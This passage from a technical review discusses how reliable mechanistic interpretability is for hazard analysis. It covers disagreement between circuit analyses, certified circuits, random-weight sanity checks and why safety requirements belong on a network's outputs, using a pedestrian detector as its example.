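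Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analyst's settings instead of the words and got a much less reassuring result. He asked whether two competent analysts would give a regulator compatible accounts of how the same model, GPT-2 small, performs one language task. He ran 15,840 combinations of settings from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. He then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a standard statement. Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

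Half of the pairs of circuits shared no more than 4% of their connections, and Mahale also found almost no agreement in what the circuits did. He therefore rejects the idea that they are different descriptions of one mechanism. The circuits did carry some information, since they were more consistent than random circuits of the same size.

Both results can be true because Makou and colleagues used the same discovery program throughout. Analysts who share a method may find interchangeable circuits, while those who use different methods may contradict each other. A standard could require everyone to use the same settings, but agreement would then show only that they had followed the same procedure.

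Other researchers have made the results less sensitive to the choice of examples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeat the search many times, each time leaving out every example with probability p, and keep a component only if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs. With high confidence, the components they keep will stay in the circuit if someone changes up to r examples, where

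r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

If p is 90% and τ is 95%, r is 5. The method works on image classifiers as well as language models, so an analyst could apply it to a network like Detect. But the guarantee applies to one fixed network and doesn't cover retrained versions of it. It also doesn't rule out a different circuit that would work equally well.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) finds that circuits in image models become more stable as the number of example pictures grows. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures how much circuits change when researchers resample the data, and finds that they change more in larger models.

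*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends richer and more targeted interventions, which could rule out some of the rival explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes comparing families of circuits that carry out the same algorithm, rather than single circuits. That could help analysts agree on what a network computes, but an engineer would still need to know where a part is to monitor or repair it.

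Méloux and colleagues themselves offer a more practical reply, that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently and make the same predictions. Whether a hazard analyst can also accept more than one explanation depends on what the explanation is for.

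### What an analyst can use

The table gives a judgement of each kind of division. "Not shown" means that the studies described here did not establish it.

| Division | Parts with names | Nearly all behaviour | One division | Survives retraining | Separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission phases | Yes | Not at the joins | No, analysts choose | Yes | No |
| Circuits | Sometimes | One task at a time | No | The mechanism may, the neurons often don't | Sometimes |
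| Sparse features | Often | No | No | Not shown | Not shown |
| Pieces of the weights | Often | No | Partly | Not shown | One edit, with side effects |
| Weight-sparse models | Often | On simple tasks | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Separately trained networks | Yes | Yes | Yes, by design | Yes | If the next network tolerates the new errors |

Current methods are good enough to suggest tests. If an analyst suspects from a circuit that Detect relies heavily on legs, testers can collect pictures of people in long coats, in wheelchairs and behind parked cars. If Detect misses them, the hazard is real, whether or not the analyst understood the circuit correctly. Otherwise, the team has lost a few days. Competing explanations can even help, because each may suggest a different test.

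Explanations can also reveal accidental patterns in the training data. In an ordinary circuit for recognising crocodiles, Anani and colleagues found neurons that responded to birds. Their more stable circuit left these neurons out. A tester who saw the bird neurons would know to try images of crocodiles with no birds nearby. Similarly, a tester who found that Detect's circuit responded to the stripes of a crossing would try images of pedestrians elsewhere on the road.

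Before spending money on new pictures, the analyst should repeat the analysis on a copy of Detect with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several popular methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. If the random copy also seems to contain a leg detector, the original finding is probably worthless.

After a failure, engineers can use patching on the exact version that failed. If Detect missed a child, they can check whether information about the child disappeared in the early layers or reached the later ones but had too little effect on the score. Early loss would suggest collecting more pictures of small figures, and too little effect on the score would suggest examining how the network weights that information. Either way, they would have to confirm the remedy by testing all of Detect.

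None of the methods for dividing a trained network supports setting safety requirements for its internal parts. Suppose the car maker required Detect's leg-finding part to respond to 99% of visible legs. The part could meet that requirement while Detect missed the pedestrian for a reason the explanation left out. Another analyst might find an equally good circuit with no leg-finding part. Retraining could also move the function to other neurons.

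For the same reasons, an explanation of a network can't show that a hazard is absent. An analyst who finds no part of Detect that responds to billboards can't conclude that billboards never cause ghost braking, because Bushnaq and colleagues could wreck their model's output using only pieces their method had marked as unneeded. The car maker would have to place its requirements on Detect's output, or divide the job between separately trained networks and test what passes between them.
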